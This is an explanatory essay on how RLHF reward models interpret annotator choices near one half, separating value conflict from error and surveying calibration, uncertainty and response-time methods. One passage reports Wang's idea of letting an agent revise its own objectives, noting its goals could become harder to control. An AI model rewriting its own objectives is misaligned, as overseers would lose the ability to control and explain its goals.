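The software applies sampling temperature later, when the trained model generates text. It divides the model's scores for possible next words by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a higher temperature gives more varied text. This temperature is unrelated to how consistently the annotator chose.

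### Doubling every difference

Error and value conflict predict different effects when the difference between two options grows. Suppose an annotator always prefers A but makes logistic errors of a fixed size. Doubling the value difference doubles the log odds from 0.405 to 0.81, which raises the probability of choosing A from 60 to 69 percent. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) gives the reverse case, in which doubling the temperature has the same effect as halving every value difference, so a simulated annotator's accuracy falls from 90 to 75 percent.

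Now suppose the annotator makes no errors but switches between the two weightings in the earlier three-answer example, and 60 percent of days are accuracy days. A is 6 points better than B on accuracy days and 6 points worse on kindness days. Doubling all the differences makes these gaps 12 points, but the annotator still picks A on 60 percent of days.

A researcher who knew the annotator's average values would see A's lead grow from 1.2 points to 2.4. To fit the same 60 percent, they would have to raise the temperature from about 3 to about 6. The annotator would seem half as rational as before, despite having made no mistakes. The fitted temperature includes the effect of the conflict, but it doesn't show which values conflict or how often each one prevails.

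Hosseini and colleagues found something similar in a simulation. They gave each annotator a coefficient that could be positive, zero or negative, so that a model could reverse the labels of someone who consistently chose the worse option. For a simulated annotator who followed the true reward on some comparisons and its opposite on others, the learned coefficient was near zero or slightly positive. A person who alternates between two firm but opposing standards would therefore get a coefficient much like that of someone who clicks at random.

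The doubling test assumes that errors stay the same size, but people may misjudge large trade-offs by more than small ones. If their errors grow in proportion to the differences, the probability will stay at 60 percent even without any value conflict. A rise to 69 percent would therefore be better evidence against pure switching than a constant 60 percent would be for it. The test is also much easier to run on payments, which can simply be doubled, than on story reviews, where one review would have to be made twice as accurate relative to another.

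### When each question has its own multiplier

So far, each person has had one β for all questions. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, lets it vary from question to question. The idea comes from the economic theory of rational inattention, in which people examine their options only as closely as the effort seems worthwhile. For each question, the log odds are

default + β × (difference in value).

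The default is a pull toward one option regardless of its value, perhaps because it comes first or has a familiar format. The multiplier β is higher when the relevant difference is easier to notice. An option's "value" here means what the person would conclude it is worth after taking in all the relevant information.

An even split can then mean that two answers are close in value, or that they differ a lot in a way that is hard to see. For example, A's criticism might depend on a subtle misreading of the plot. Annotators who miss it may split evenly between A and B, even though it would matter to them if they noticed it.

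Xing proves that Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce such choices exactly if and only if the log odds add up to zero around every cycle. For three answers X, Y and Z, this means

log odds(X over Y) + log odds(Y over Z) + log odds(Z over X) = 0.

The condition holds if there are no defaults and every pair has the same β, because a common β only rescales the values. It also holds if the defaults act as a fixed bonus for each answer, but the scores then include the bonus. It usually fails if β varies between pairs.

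When it fails, Bradley–Terry can get the ranking wrong even though every majority is right. In Xing's example, X is worth 2 points, Y is worth 1 and Z is worth 0. There are no defaults, and one version of the numbers is:

| Pair | Difference in value | β | Log odds | Choices of the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X and Y | 1 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 60% |
| X and Z | 2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 60% |
| Y and Z | 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 88% |

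The log odds around the cycle add up to 0.4 + 2.0 − 0.4 = 2 rather than 0, so no scores fit exactly. If each pair appears equally often, the closest fit scores Y at 1.11, X at 0.98 and Z at 0. Bradley–Terry then ranks options by their average share of wins, as the Borda count does. X wins 60 percent of its comparisons on average. Y wins only 40 percent against X, but its advantage over Z is easy to see, so it wins 88 percent against Z and ranks first with an average of 64 percent.

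Value conflict could produce the same percentages. If X is accurate and both Y and Z are kind, an annotator might waver between X and either of the others but usually prefer Y to Z. In that case, X may have no fixed value that makes the 60 percent majorities correct. Xing's model assumes that such a value exists and that the annotator has trouble seeing it.

The choices can't settle the matter, because with suitable defaults, any values can fit any choice probabilities. For example, log odds of 0.405 for A over B could mean that A is 0.405 points better, with a β of 1 and no default. They could also mean that B is 2 points better, with a β of 0.5 and a default of 1.405 in A's favor. Without defaults, the majority must favor the better answer, but the choices still don't determine how much better it is. Xing concludes that more labels or a larger reward model can't solve this without further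 assumptions.

A low β also makes labels much less informative. Suppose there is no default, β is known, and a researcher wants at most a 5 percent chance of misidentifying the better answer. Xing's formula requires at least 21 labels if β times the value difference is 0.4, and more than 2,000 if the product is 0.04.

### Xing's two case studies

Xing tested the cycle condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two chatbots. Without ties and rarely compared pairs, the data covered 32 chatbots and 15,001 votes. About 4.2 percent of the variation in the log odds was cyclic, meaning that no set of scores could represent it. Sampling noise alone would produce 2.5 percent on average, and would produce this much less than 1 percent of the time.

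The misfit was small, however, a loss of about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison. When Xing counted each tie as half a win for each chatbot, the evidence weakened (p = 0.06). The votes also came from many people and prompts, and combining them can create cycles even if each person has a consistent ranking. As Xing acknowledges, the result is consistent with uneven attention but doesn't show that attention was the cause.

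In the other case study, 25 people made 31,854 judgments about which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so Xing knew the true differences and could estimate a multiplier for each person. The multipliers ranged from 0.45 to 2.70, a sixfold difference.

The experiment also recorded response times and eye movements. People took 2.2 seconds on average to choose when the bars were equally close to the target, and 1.4 seconds when the difference was largest. A single choice carried almost no information about the size of the difference, while the response time carried a little (0.035 bits). Looking at one bar for a second longer than the other was associated with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, nearly as much as a one-step improvement in its angle. But people may look longer at an option because they are already leaning toward it.

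So response times could help separate a close comparison from one where the difference is hard to detect. The bar task can't show whether response times would also reveal value conflict, because it had a correct answer and only one standard.

### Frequent choices and important ones

A high choice frequency can also exaggerate how much a difference matters. Whitfill and Slocum give the example of correcting a spelling error and correcting dangerous medical advice. If people choose each correction 99 percent of the time, Bradley–Terry gives both a score difference of 4.6.

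Suppose an annotator would pay 10 cents for the spelling correction and $10 for the medical one. If we measure value in dollars, β would have to be 46 for the first comparison and 0.46 for the second. The difference wouldn't mean that the annotator was a hundred times more rational about spelling, because a tiny improvement can be as obvious as a vital one.

Whitfill and Slocum tested whether prices lead to better training decisions. They used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, so that labelers could say which model they preferred overall. They then trained on the labelers' separate judgments of the three prompts, using either standard DPO or a version that included the prices. The price version favored a model that the labeler liked at least as much as the alternative in 90 percent of 401 cases, compared with 83 percent for DPO. In the 48 cases where the methods disagreed,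 the price version did so 92 percent of the time and DPO 33 percent.

They also trained a chatbot on the full dataset. On new pairs, the price version and DPO both favored the preferred answer about 51 percent of the time. When the researchers weighted each pair by its price, the price version scored 56.7 percent and DPO scored 52.8 percent. On pairs that differed mainly in style, the price version did worse than DPO (55.6 against 66.7 percent). Using prices therefore shifted training toward the more important comparisons but did not make the model better at predicting choices in general.

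Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the prices contradict Bradley–Terry because their distribution is more peaked than a logistic curve. This evidence is weaker, because Bradley–Terry assumes a logistic distribution for the random variation in each comparison, not for the spread of values across comparisons.

### What a wrong temperature costs

How much an error in β matters depends partly on whether the error is the same for every label. If a developer assumes a β of 1 when everyone's β is 0.5, a flexible reward model learns differences half as large, but the ranking stays the same. Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to get the ranking right. A developer can also compensate for the smaller differences by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. But if β varies between people or questions, no single adjustment can correct all the differences,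 and the ranking itself can be wrong, as with X and Y.

In *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026) trained language models on simulated labels in which a biased answer beat the correct one three times out of four. With β fixed at 0.1, 0.5, 0.9 or 1, the models gave the correct answer only about 1.7 percent of the time, down from 42.4 percent before training. Changing β for every label made almost no difference, because the labels still favored the wrong answer.

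Another language model then rated how likely each choice was to reflect a cognitive bias, and β was lowered for the choices rated likely to be biased. Accuracy rose to 67.6 percent, but it barely improved for the types of bias that the model couldn't recognize.

This method works when some choices are mistakes. Horter and colleagues assume people have true preferences, which biases can obscure, and they acknowledge the risk of paternalism. If a judge treated the annotator's choices of the kind answer as biased, the reward model would learn to favor accuracy. The conflict would disappear from the training data because the judge had taken one side.

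Errors in β also do harm when the possible rewards have a fixed size, because the model can't compensate by shrinking its scores. In Ghosal and colleagues' simulations, overestimating β did much more harm than underestimating it. Suppose someone accidentally picks an option that is 2 points worse than the alternative under their true reward. The probability of that choice is 12 percent if the model assumes a β of 1, but about 1 in 22,000 if it assumes a β of 5, so a single slip could lead the model to reject the true reward. If the person never makes mistakes, the true reward remains among the best-fitting ones at any β, so a low estimate is less dangerous.

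Fitting β to each person's feedback also helped with some systematic biases, such as shortsightedness, but not with excessive optimism. In a study with seven people, fitting β improved learning from demonstrations, which were hard to give with the controls provided. It made little difference for comparisons, where people were already close to optimal.

Ghosal and colleagues recommend using a low estimate of β when its value is uncertain. For the annotator who switches between two weightings, a low β would limit how much the model infers from any one choice between A and B. But it would also discount choices that involve no conflict. If the annotator compared A with a version that is one point more accurate, they would pick the more accurate version every time. At the temperature of about 3 that fits the six-to-four split, the model would predict that they pick it only 55 percent of the time.

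## What does a predicted probability near one half mean?

A reward model may predict that an annotator is about as likely to pick one story critique as the other. Four different states can produce that prediction, and they call for different responses:

| What is going on | What more labels would do | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The annotator finds the answers equally good | Confirm the even split | Pick either answer |
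| One answer is better in a way the annotator misses | Confirm the even split, unless someone points out the difference | Get a closer look, from an expert or with more time |
| The annotator's values conflict | Confirm the even split | Find out what the answer is for, offer both, or ask the person to decide |
| The model has seen too few similar pairs | Move the prediction toward the annotator's real choice probability | Collect labels, and rely little on the score until then |

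If an annotator picks each of two answers half the time, the choice probability estimated from n independent labels has a standard error of √(0.25 / n), which is 0.05 for 100 labels and 0.005 for 10,000. The extra labels narrow the typical range of estimates from 0.45–0.55 to 0.495–0.505, still centered on one half. If the model instead predicted 0.5 because it had never seen a similar pair, and the annotator picks the first answer 80 percent of the time, 100 labels would put the estimate near 0.8, with a standard error of 0.04.

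Misjudging why a predicted probability is near one half can lead to a worse choice. If the annotator is indifferent between two answers, picking one at random loses nothing. But if one answer is 2 points better and the annotator missed it, a random pick loses 1 point on average.

### What calibration can check

A reward model is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match how often people actually make each choice. Among comparisons where it gives the first answer a probability of 0.7, annotators should pick that answer about 70 percent of the time. *RewardUQ* (2026), which compares methods for estimating how uncertain reward models are, measures calibration with a standard metric, expected calibration error. The researchers sort the predictions into bins, find the gap between the average prediction and the actual frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its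 number of predictions. If half the predictions are 0.5 and annotators make those choices 50 percent of the time, while the other half are 0.9 but annotators make those choices only 80 percent of the time, the error is 0.05.

Suppose we have 300 pairs of answers. In 100 pairs, the two answers are nearly identical. In another 100, one answer misreads the plot, but annotators overlook the error. In the last 100, one answer is blunt and the other is kind. If annotators pick the first answer half the time in every group, a model that predicts 0.5 for all 300 pairs is perfectly calibrated, both overall and within each group, because its predicted probability matches the frequency of their choices.

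A calibrated model can also predict 0.5 because it hasn't learned what the annotator prefers. Suppose an annotator always picks the first answer in 50 pairs and always picks the second in 50 others. A model that can't distinguish the two groups will predict 0.5 for every pair and be calibrated. *RewardUQ* counts every pair in both orders, because picking A over B is the same as rejecting B in favor of A. On such a test, a model that always predicts 0.5 has no calibration error.

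In their experiments, reward models built on language models with 0.6 billion and 4 billion parameters both had calibration errors below 0.1, but the smaller model's predictions clustered more closely around 0.5. Both models used the same training data and test pairs, so the extra predictions near 0.5 came from the smaller model's limits, not from the annotators.

### Scarce data or varying labels?

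Researchers call uncertainty from scarce data epistemic, and uncertainty from variation in the labels aleatoric. A single Bradley–Terry score doesn't measure either, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) notes. A common remedy is to train several reward models from different random starting points and check whether their scores agree.

If p is a model's predicted probability, the total variance of a yes-or-no label splits into two parts:

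total variance = variance of p across the models + average of p(1 − p).

The first part estimates the uncertainty from scarce data, and the second estimates the uncertainty in the labels. Here are two sets of five models with the same average prediction:

| Predictions of the five models | Average | Scarce data | Labels | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
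| 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.25 |

The models in the second row disagree, so more labels would probably help. To detect disagreement, comparing the models' probabilities works better than comparing their raw scores, because two models can agree about every choice while one scores both answers 5 and the other scores both 0. To avoid this problem, *RewardUQ* adds a penalty that pulls scores toward zero.

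*Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) estimates the uncertainty due to scarce data from disagreement between models, and the uncertainty in the labels from the spread of repeated human ratings. *JUCAL* (2026), a paper on classification, says that collecting more labelled examples is more promising when most of the uncertainty comes from scarce data, while measuring more about each example is more promising when most of it comes from the labels. For the blunt and kind critiques, a developer could measure more by recording whether the writer is about to revise the story or has just finished a first draft.

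The uncertainty that comes from the labels still combines indifference, missed differences and value conflict. Researchers usually call it irreducible, but pointing out a plot error that labelers missed could reduce it considerably.

### Rewards with a spread

Some reward models predict a range of possible rewards for each answer. The simplest version gives each answer a bell curve with a mean r and a standard deviation s, as in Thurstone's law with zero correlation:

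P(A over B) = Φ((r(A) − r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

If the means are equal, the probability is one half however wide the curves are. *Sample-Adaptive Latent Rewards for Uncertainty-Guided Diffusion Post-Training* (2026) points out that labels on such a pair give no first-order signal about the spread, meaning a small change in the spread doesn't affect how well the model fits. So an even split between A and B can't show how much the annotator's view of either answer varies. Comparisons with other answers can help, since an answer with a wide spread sometimes loses to a much worse one.

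Even then, comparisons leave the unit of value open, just as they do for the temperature. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, fix the unit by asking whether each answer is above two quality thresholds, which they call anchors. If z₁ and z₂ are the normal-curve values for the shares of judgments above the lower threshold t₁ and the upper threshold t₂, then

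s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂) and r = t₁ + s × z₁.

Suppose the thresholds are 4 and 6. If an answer exceeds 4 in 69 percent of judgments and 6 in 31 percent, its mean is 5 and its standard deviation is 2. If another answer exceeds 4 in 98 percent of judgments and 6 in 2 percent, its mean is also 5, but its standard deviation is only about 0.5. Comparing the two answers directly would give an even split, which isn't enough to work out either answer's mean or standard deviation.

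The anchors improved accuracy in tests. On one benchmark, reward models trained on the MultiPref dataset scored 82.1 percent with the best anchor labels, versus 71.7 percent for Bradley–Terry and 73.2 percent for a bell-curve model without anchors. But the anchor labels came from other reward models and from language models acting as judges, and this extra information may explain some of the improvement. The labels also don't record how one person's opinion varies.

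*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) replaces the bell curve with a probability for each rating on a scale. The paper interprets a wide distribution as uncertainty and several peaks as disagreement between annotators. But its training objective can produce two peaks from any even split. On a scale from 1 to 9, the model can fit a 50–50 split perfectly by giving A a rating of 5 with certainty and B an equal chance of 1 or 9, or by swapping the two distributions. An indifferent annotator's labels would support either solution.

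Separate spreads also don't capture how the values of similar answers rise and fall together in value conflict. In the earlier example, A was worth 8 points on accuracy days and 2 on kindness days, for a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 3. A version with 5 percent more accuracy has a mean of 5.25 and a standard deviation of 3.15. A model that treats these spreads as independent predicts that the annotator will pick the improved version only about 52 percent of the time, although they would pick it every time.

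Some developers subtract a penalty for the spread, so that the policy avoids answers with uncertain rewards. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* warns that this helps only if the spread reflects a lack of data. If it reflects conflict, the penalty favors compromises. For example, subtracting half of A's standard deviation lowers A's score from 5 to 3.5, below the original compromise C, which scores 4 on both kinds of day.

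### Do reward models notice contested pairs?

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested whether reward models can recognize pairs on which annotators disagree in *Diverging Preferences*. They used individual judgments from MultiPref, where four people compared each pair, and HelpSteer2, where three to five people rated each answer. After setting aside ties and slight preferences, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39 percent of MultiPref pairs and 24 percent of HelpSteer2 pairs.

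The researchers examined samples of these pairs by hand and concluded that personal tastes or unclear prompts influenced more than 75 percent of the disagreements. Length played a part in 38 percent of the MultiPref sample and 44 percent of the HelpSteer2 sample. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 percent and 24 percent, respectively. These categories overlap, and the researchers agreed only moderately when they classified the same examples independently.

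Ordinary reward models didn't single out the contested pairs. One model trained on HelpSteer2's combined ratings scored the two answers an average of 1.57 points apart when annotators agreed on a winner and 1.22 points apart when they disagreed. A language model judge picked a winner in 73.1 percent of the agreed MultiPref pairs and 73.8 percent of the contested ones.

Zhang and colleagues then used small score differences to predict which pairs were contested, meaning that they had strong preferences on both sides. In a Bradley–Terry model, a small score difference means a predicted probability near one half. They measured the chance that a method ranks a random contested pair above a random uncontested one, which is 0.5 for random guessing. The single-score models got between 0.40 and 0.49, so a near-even prediction was no better than chance at finding contested pairs.

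Models that predicted distributions scored from 0.55 to 0.65. Zhang and colleagues' bell-curve model also learned from how strongly people preferred an answer. It treats a reward difference within 0.5 points of zero as a tie and a difference above 1.5 points as a strong preference. If the average difference is zero and its standard deviation is 0.5, the model predicts ties 68 percent of the time and almost no strong preferences. If the standard deviation is 3, it predicts ties 13 percent of the time and strong preferences, either way, 62 percent of the time. Graded labels can therefore distinguish indifference from strong but opposing judgments, although those judgments could still be mistakes.

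*Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) reports a newer test on the HelpSteer2 judgments. The predicted distributions had several peaks more often where human ratings differed more. This suggests that the peaks reflect real differences in the ratings, although an even split alone can also produce them.

These tests concern disagreement between people, which can arise even if nobody is torn. Experts disagree too. *Whose Gold?* (2026) found that the two experts who judged each MultiPref pair disagreed 50.1 percent of the time. Asking each person twice would show how much of the disagreement comes from lasting differences because, as Saravanan and colleagues show, these make two people disagree more often than one person disagrees with themselves. If a group splits evenly, two random members disagree half the time. Each member would also contradict themselves half the time if everyone were tossing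 a coin, but never if everyone had a firm view.

### Leaving hard choices to a person

In *Human in the Loop!*, Chang proposes designing machines to recognize when two options are on a par, then stop and wait for a person to decide. She thinks a machine may toss a coin when it is uncertain, the options are incomparable, or the relevant concept is vague, but never just because the options are on a par. To follow this rule, a system would have to distinguish value conflict from ignorance, and it can't do that from a predicted probability of one half alone.

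Chang wants a person involved because people can make one option better for themselves by committing to it. In Cherwell's interview *Ruth Chang* (2026), she argues that machines can't do this for us. A machine might predict the commitment, but according to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *Write-up of Ethics in AI Colloquium*, she thinks its values will drift from ours unless the person actually commits. For example, even if a reward model correctly predicts that most writers will settle on blunt criticism, on Chang's view that doesn't make bluntness better for a writer who hasn't yet decided.

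Goodman (2021) defends Chang's theory in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence* but sees no obvious way to tell in advance when someone will face a hard choice. Afterwards, we can't tell from the choice itself whether the options were on a par.

In *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, Wang (2025) argues that the difficulty comes from how AI agents choose. A system that adds up weighted objectives always finds either a winner or a tie. It could instead list every option that no other option beats on all objectives, but that list is too broad because it can include both preventing a genocide and having a piece of cake. Wang also rejects treating a near-even probability as the sign of a hard choice, because equally good options or uncertainty can produce one too. Chatbots can describe a choice as hard, but Wang regards this as predicting what people would write, not as weighing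 the options.

Wang gives three reasons why this matters. If several ways of weighing values are acceptable, a system with one fixed set of weights can't match people who recognize all of them. People may also distrust an agent that never finds a choice hard. And training on choices becomes unreliable, because someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, picked arbitrarily, or formed the preference while deciding.

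Wang suggests using a group of reward models with slightly different weights and treating a choice as settled only if they all rank the same answer higher. If their rankings differ, they can still differ after a small improvement to one answer, as on Levi's account.

In an ordinary group of reward models, each model estimates the same reward, and their disagreement should shrink with more data. Wang's models represent different acceptable weightings, so their disagreement should remain. Someone still has to decide which weightings are acceptable, because an even split between A and B is consistent with either a wide or a narrow range of weights. Wang doesn't test the idea and expects it to be slower and more expensive than using one model.

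### Is it worth asking?

Asking a person takes time, and the choice may not matter much. Wang points out that a self-driving car could meet many hard choices on one trip, and handing each one to the driver would be dangerous and pointless. Tossing a coin to choose between holidays in Lisbon and Barcelona seems entirely appropriate. Ordinary software has also made choices for people for decades without identifying which were hard.

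Contested pairs are also hard to detect reliably. Zhang and colleagues' best detector scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2, where about 15 percent of pairs were contested, with strong preferences on both sides. If the detector's ratings for contested and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, a threshold that catches half of the contested pairs would also flag about 30 percent of the others. Out of 1,000 pairs, it would flag 75 contested ones correctly and about 250 others by mistake.

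Chang's rule partly accommodates the objection. It prohibits a coin toss justified only by how the options compare, but she treats saving time as a separate reason, which could justify a quick pick. Wang likewise recommends focusing on agents that make fewer or slower decisions. For cases where stopping to ask isn't practical, Wang considers letting an agent revise its own objectives until it prefers one option. The agent might then be easier to hold accountable than if it had tossed a coin, but its goals could also become harder to control and explain.

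A choice that is harmless once may also matter when a system repeats it. Policy training can turn a slight difference in scores into nearly the same answer every time, so a chatbot might give almost every writer the blunt critique even though nobody decided to prioritize bluntness. The chatbot could avoid this without stopping by giving one critique and offering the other, which adds only one sentence for the writer to read.

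## How can preference data show conflict separately from error?

To learn why an annotator chooses the blunt answer A and the kind answer B equally often, researchers have to collect more than those choices. They can repeat questions, change one answer slightly, ask about accuracy and kindness separately, offer more response options, or record how sure annotators are and how long they take.

### A small-improvement test

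We can turn the small-improvement argument into an experiment in which one annotator answers three comparisons 20 times each. Suppose the annotator picks A over B 10 times. We add a useful criticism to A, and the annotator picks the improved A over the original 18 times. The third comparison is between B and the improved A.

Under Bradley–Terry, log odds add, so the log odds of choosing improved A over B are ln(9) = 2.197 for improved A over A plus 0 for A over B. Improved A should therefore beat B with a probability of 90 percent, or about 18 times in 20. If the annotator's values conflict, one more criticism matters little beside the large differences in accuracy and kindness, so improved A should win only slightly more than half the time. At 55 percent, it would win about 11 times in 20. Similarly, the child in Savage's example still hesitates after one bicycle gains a bell.

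If we count 14 wins or fewer as a sign of conflict, we would misclassify someone whose true probability is 90 percent about 1 percent of the time, and miss someone whose true probability is 55 percent about 6 percent of the time. But the other two comparisons also give only estimates. With 11 wins, the log odds for improved A over B are 0.20, which is 2.00 below the Bradley–Terry prediction. The standard error of that gap is 0.98, so 60 comparisons are barely enough to detect it. At two minutes each, they would take two hours. Running the test on four pairs of answers would halve the standard error of the average gap but take a full working day.

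The improvement has to be noticeable, but too small to settle a real conflict. Testing increasingly large improvements would show how large one must be to settle the choice.

A result of 11 wins would be evidence against Bradley–Terry, but some kinds of error could still explain it. The added criticism is easy to spot next to an otherwise identical answer and harder to spot next to a completely different one. In Xing's model of limited attention, the same improvement in value could produce log odds of 2.197 in the first comparison and 0.20 in the second if the multiplier were about one-eleventh as large in the second. To check this, we could point out the added criticism before the annotator compares the improved A with B. If the annotator still picks the improved A only 11 times, they weren't simply overlooking the criticism. A rise to 18 would be harder to interpret, because pointing out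 the criticism may suggest to the annotator that it should decide their choice.

### Repeating a question without getting a remembered answer

Memory can hide both error and conflict. An annotator who remembers picking B may pick it again without rereading, which would turn an even split into 20 identical answers. Wanting to seem consistent has the same effect. In the online lottery experiment by Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, most people who noticed the repeats said they had tried to give the same answers.

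The comparisons can also influence one another. Someone who has just picked the improved A for its extra criticism may look for that criticism in the next comparison, which would push the result toward 18. So it makes sense to ask about the improved A and B first in each session, and to put unrelated questions between comparisons. Each session should include all three comparisons, so that a gradual change of mind affects them equally.

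Using 20 different stories once each would avoid the memory problem, but differences between the stories could then look like inconsistency in the annotator. An annotator might always prefer blunt answers for experienced writers and kind answers for beginners. If half the stories came from each group, the annotator would split evenly between blunt and kind answers despite following a consistent rule.

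Ghafouri and colleagues list what a dataset needs for several such checks:

- To test whether answers last, it needs the same items in different sessions.
- To test for effects of wording, it needs equivalent items in different words.
- To test for effects of position, it needs a random order of presentation.
- To test how someone understands a criterion, it needs several items on that criterion and a record of who answered.

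The last check is necessary because repeating a comparison can't reveal a stable misunderstanding. For example, an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will seem reliable.

Repeated judgments are also hard to collect. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* analyzed judgments from 87 participants, but only ten people returned for the retest. Because "slightly better" judgments proved inconsistent, the researchers used only the "much better" ones to test models. This gave them clearer labels, but a researcher looking for conflict might need the excluded judgments.

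Some people may switch between answers because they care about the system's overall behavior. In *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, Flanigan and Si (2026) study priorities such as equal treatment, where the right decision in one case depends on decisions in other cases. They prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal some of these priorities, even if the researcher knows that a person might have them. For example, an annotator who wants a chatbot to be blunt about half the time might deliberately alternate between blunt and gentler replies. To learn that this was deliberate, the researcher would have to ask about the overall pattern.

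### Rating each value

Researchers can ask annotators to rate accuracy and kindness separately each time they compare A and B. If an annotator's choice changes but the ratings don't, the annotator probably sees the same qualities in the answers each time. The different choice is then more likely to come from a change in how they weigh the two values, or from a slip in responding. If A's accuracy rating falls whenever they pick B, they may have missed a correct criticism on those occasions.

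Annotators' choices may also influence their ratings. Someone who has already settled on B may rate it higher on everything. Asking for the ratings first would reduce this problem, but it might prompt annotators to weigh the values more carefully than they normally would.

Every rating adds work, and someone has to decide in advance which values to ask about. Flanigan and Si propose first asking people to describe their priorities in their own words, then interpreting their comparisons in light of them. Some researchers instead give annotators a numerical weighting and ask which option is better under it. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, object that annotators then have to put numbers on each value as well as combine them. A fixed weighting would also decide the trade-off in advance, as an assigned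 reward does.

### Buttons for "equal" and "cannot compare"

Extra buttons let annotators report indifference and conflict separately, and add little work. Flanigan and Si distinguish the two by a person's reasons. A person is conflicted when they have strong reasons on both sides, as when a runaway trolley will kill either their mother or 1,000 other people. They are indifferent when they have no real reason on either side, as when the trolley will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag.

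Flanigan and Si simulated a person who weighs several features and found that reports of indecision could greatly reduce the number of questions needed to learn the person's preferences. Even one button for both kinds of indecision helped. When the simulated person had to choose and settled conflicts at random or by a rule the learner didn't expect, learning became much less accurate on some measures and slightly less on others.

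Real people may use the buttons differently. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) examined votes on websites where people compare two chatbots' answers and can declare a draw. The difficulty and subjectivity of the question predicted draws better than the closeness of the chatbots' ratings did. If a question is easy, for instance, both chatbots will probably answer it well. So a draw provides little evidence about which chatbot is better in general, and on subjective questions it may mean that the voter had no clear standard.

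A "cannot compare" answer is also ambiguous, as it was for the clips that Christiano and colleagues discarded. Drago and colleagues distinguish incomparability due to conflicting objectives from that due to missing information, an unclear request or irrationality. A separate button for "I don't understand the question" might help to tell these apart.

Some people may also press a button to avoid a hard decision, or because they think not choosing is fairer, as in the kidney survey with a coin-flip option. Drago and colleagues cite experiments in which people put off decisions more often when the options conflicted (Tversky and Shafir, 1992) and when the options were similarly attractive (Dhar, 1997). An option to defer therefore attracts people in both situations, but it may still improve the remaining answers. In a study by Costa-Gomes and colleagues (2022), people who could defer chose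 more consistently than people who had to choose.

### Strength and confidence

Annotators can also say how strongly they prefer an answer or how sure they are. As with graded labels from several people, strong but opposite preferences from one person would make indifference unlikely, though some could still be mistakes. Low confidence is even harder to interpret, because a person may be unsure due to a conflict, a lack of knowledge or a very small difference between the answers.

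Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, tested whether such labels improve reward models. They ranked each annotator's comparisons by strength of preference and trained a reward model to give larger score differences to stronger preferences. Ranking within each annotator accounts for some people using words like "clearly" more freely than others.

Kaufmann and colleagues used MultiPref, in which annotators marked each preference as slight or clear. On a separate benchmark, using these labels improved accuracy by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, which could easily have been chance (p = 0.41). Using agreement among four annotators improved it by 3.0 points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that people's reports of how strongly they prefer something are noisy. Agreement between people seems to be a better guide to strength, but it can't show whether any one of them is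 torn.

### Response times

Software can record response times without any extra work for annotators. Most methods that use them rely on the drift-diffusion model from psychology. In this model, a person gathers noisy evidence for A or B until the total reaches a threshold in one direction. If v is the difference in value and a is the threshold, then

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2av))

average time = a × tanh(av) / v, or a² if v is zero.

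Here tanh(av) rises from 0 toward 1 as av grows. The first formula is Bradley–Terry with a score difference of 2av. In the second, people decide faster when the options are further apart in value.

Response times could distinguish some kinds of even split. If a is 1 and an annotator is always indifferent, the average time is 1 unit. If A is 3 points better on half of all days and 3 points worse on the rest, the annotator still picks A half the time, but the average time is only 0.33 units. If an annotator feels torn every time and their reasons for A and B cancel out, the model predicts that they will be just as slow as an indifferent annotator.

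Response times could also help with the earlier example of the compromise answer C. The original C was 4 points worse than A on accuracy days and 2 points better on kindness days. For the improved C, these gaps were 2 and 4 points. The annotator's choices between A and C were evenly split in both cases. In the drift-diffusion model with a = 1, they would still be almost even, but the times would differ:

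| Version of C | Average time on accuracy days (usually picks A) | Average time on kindness days (usually picks C) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| Improved | 0.48 | 0.25 |

The annotator picks A faster when A is better on average, and picks C faster when C is.

Echenique, Fallah and colleagues (2026), in *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, use this idea to estimate the average difference in value. They study many anonymous people who each choose once, but the mathematics also covers one person whose values change between occasions. The method weights each choice according to its response time. If everyone has the same threshold, the weighted average approaches the true average difference as data accumulate, even if the researcher doesn't know the threshold in advance. Echenique and colleagues tested the method on simulated data and on people's choices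 between payments at different times. It did as well as a version supplied with the threshold, while a method that used only choices remained biased.

*In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) gives a related theoretical result for models that adapt to new people from examples. Choices alone aren't always enough for these models to adapt, but choices and response times together are enough if people follow the drift-diffusion model.

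Response times are especially useful when someone almost always picks the same option. With a = 1, a value difference of 3 makes someone pick the better option 99.8 percent of the time, and a difference of 6 makes the choice practically certain. Telling these two differences apart from choices alone would take a huge number of choices, but the average response time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, prove that using response times can greatly reduce the error in learned rewards when the rewards are large. They tested the method on synthetic and partly synthetic data, including a task with images.

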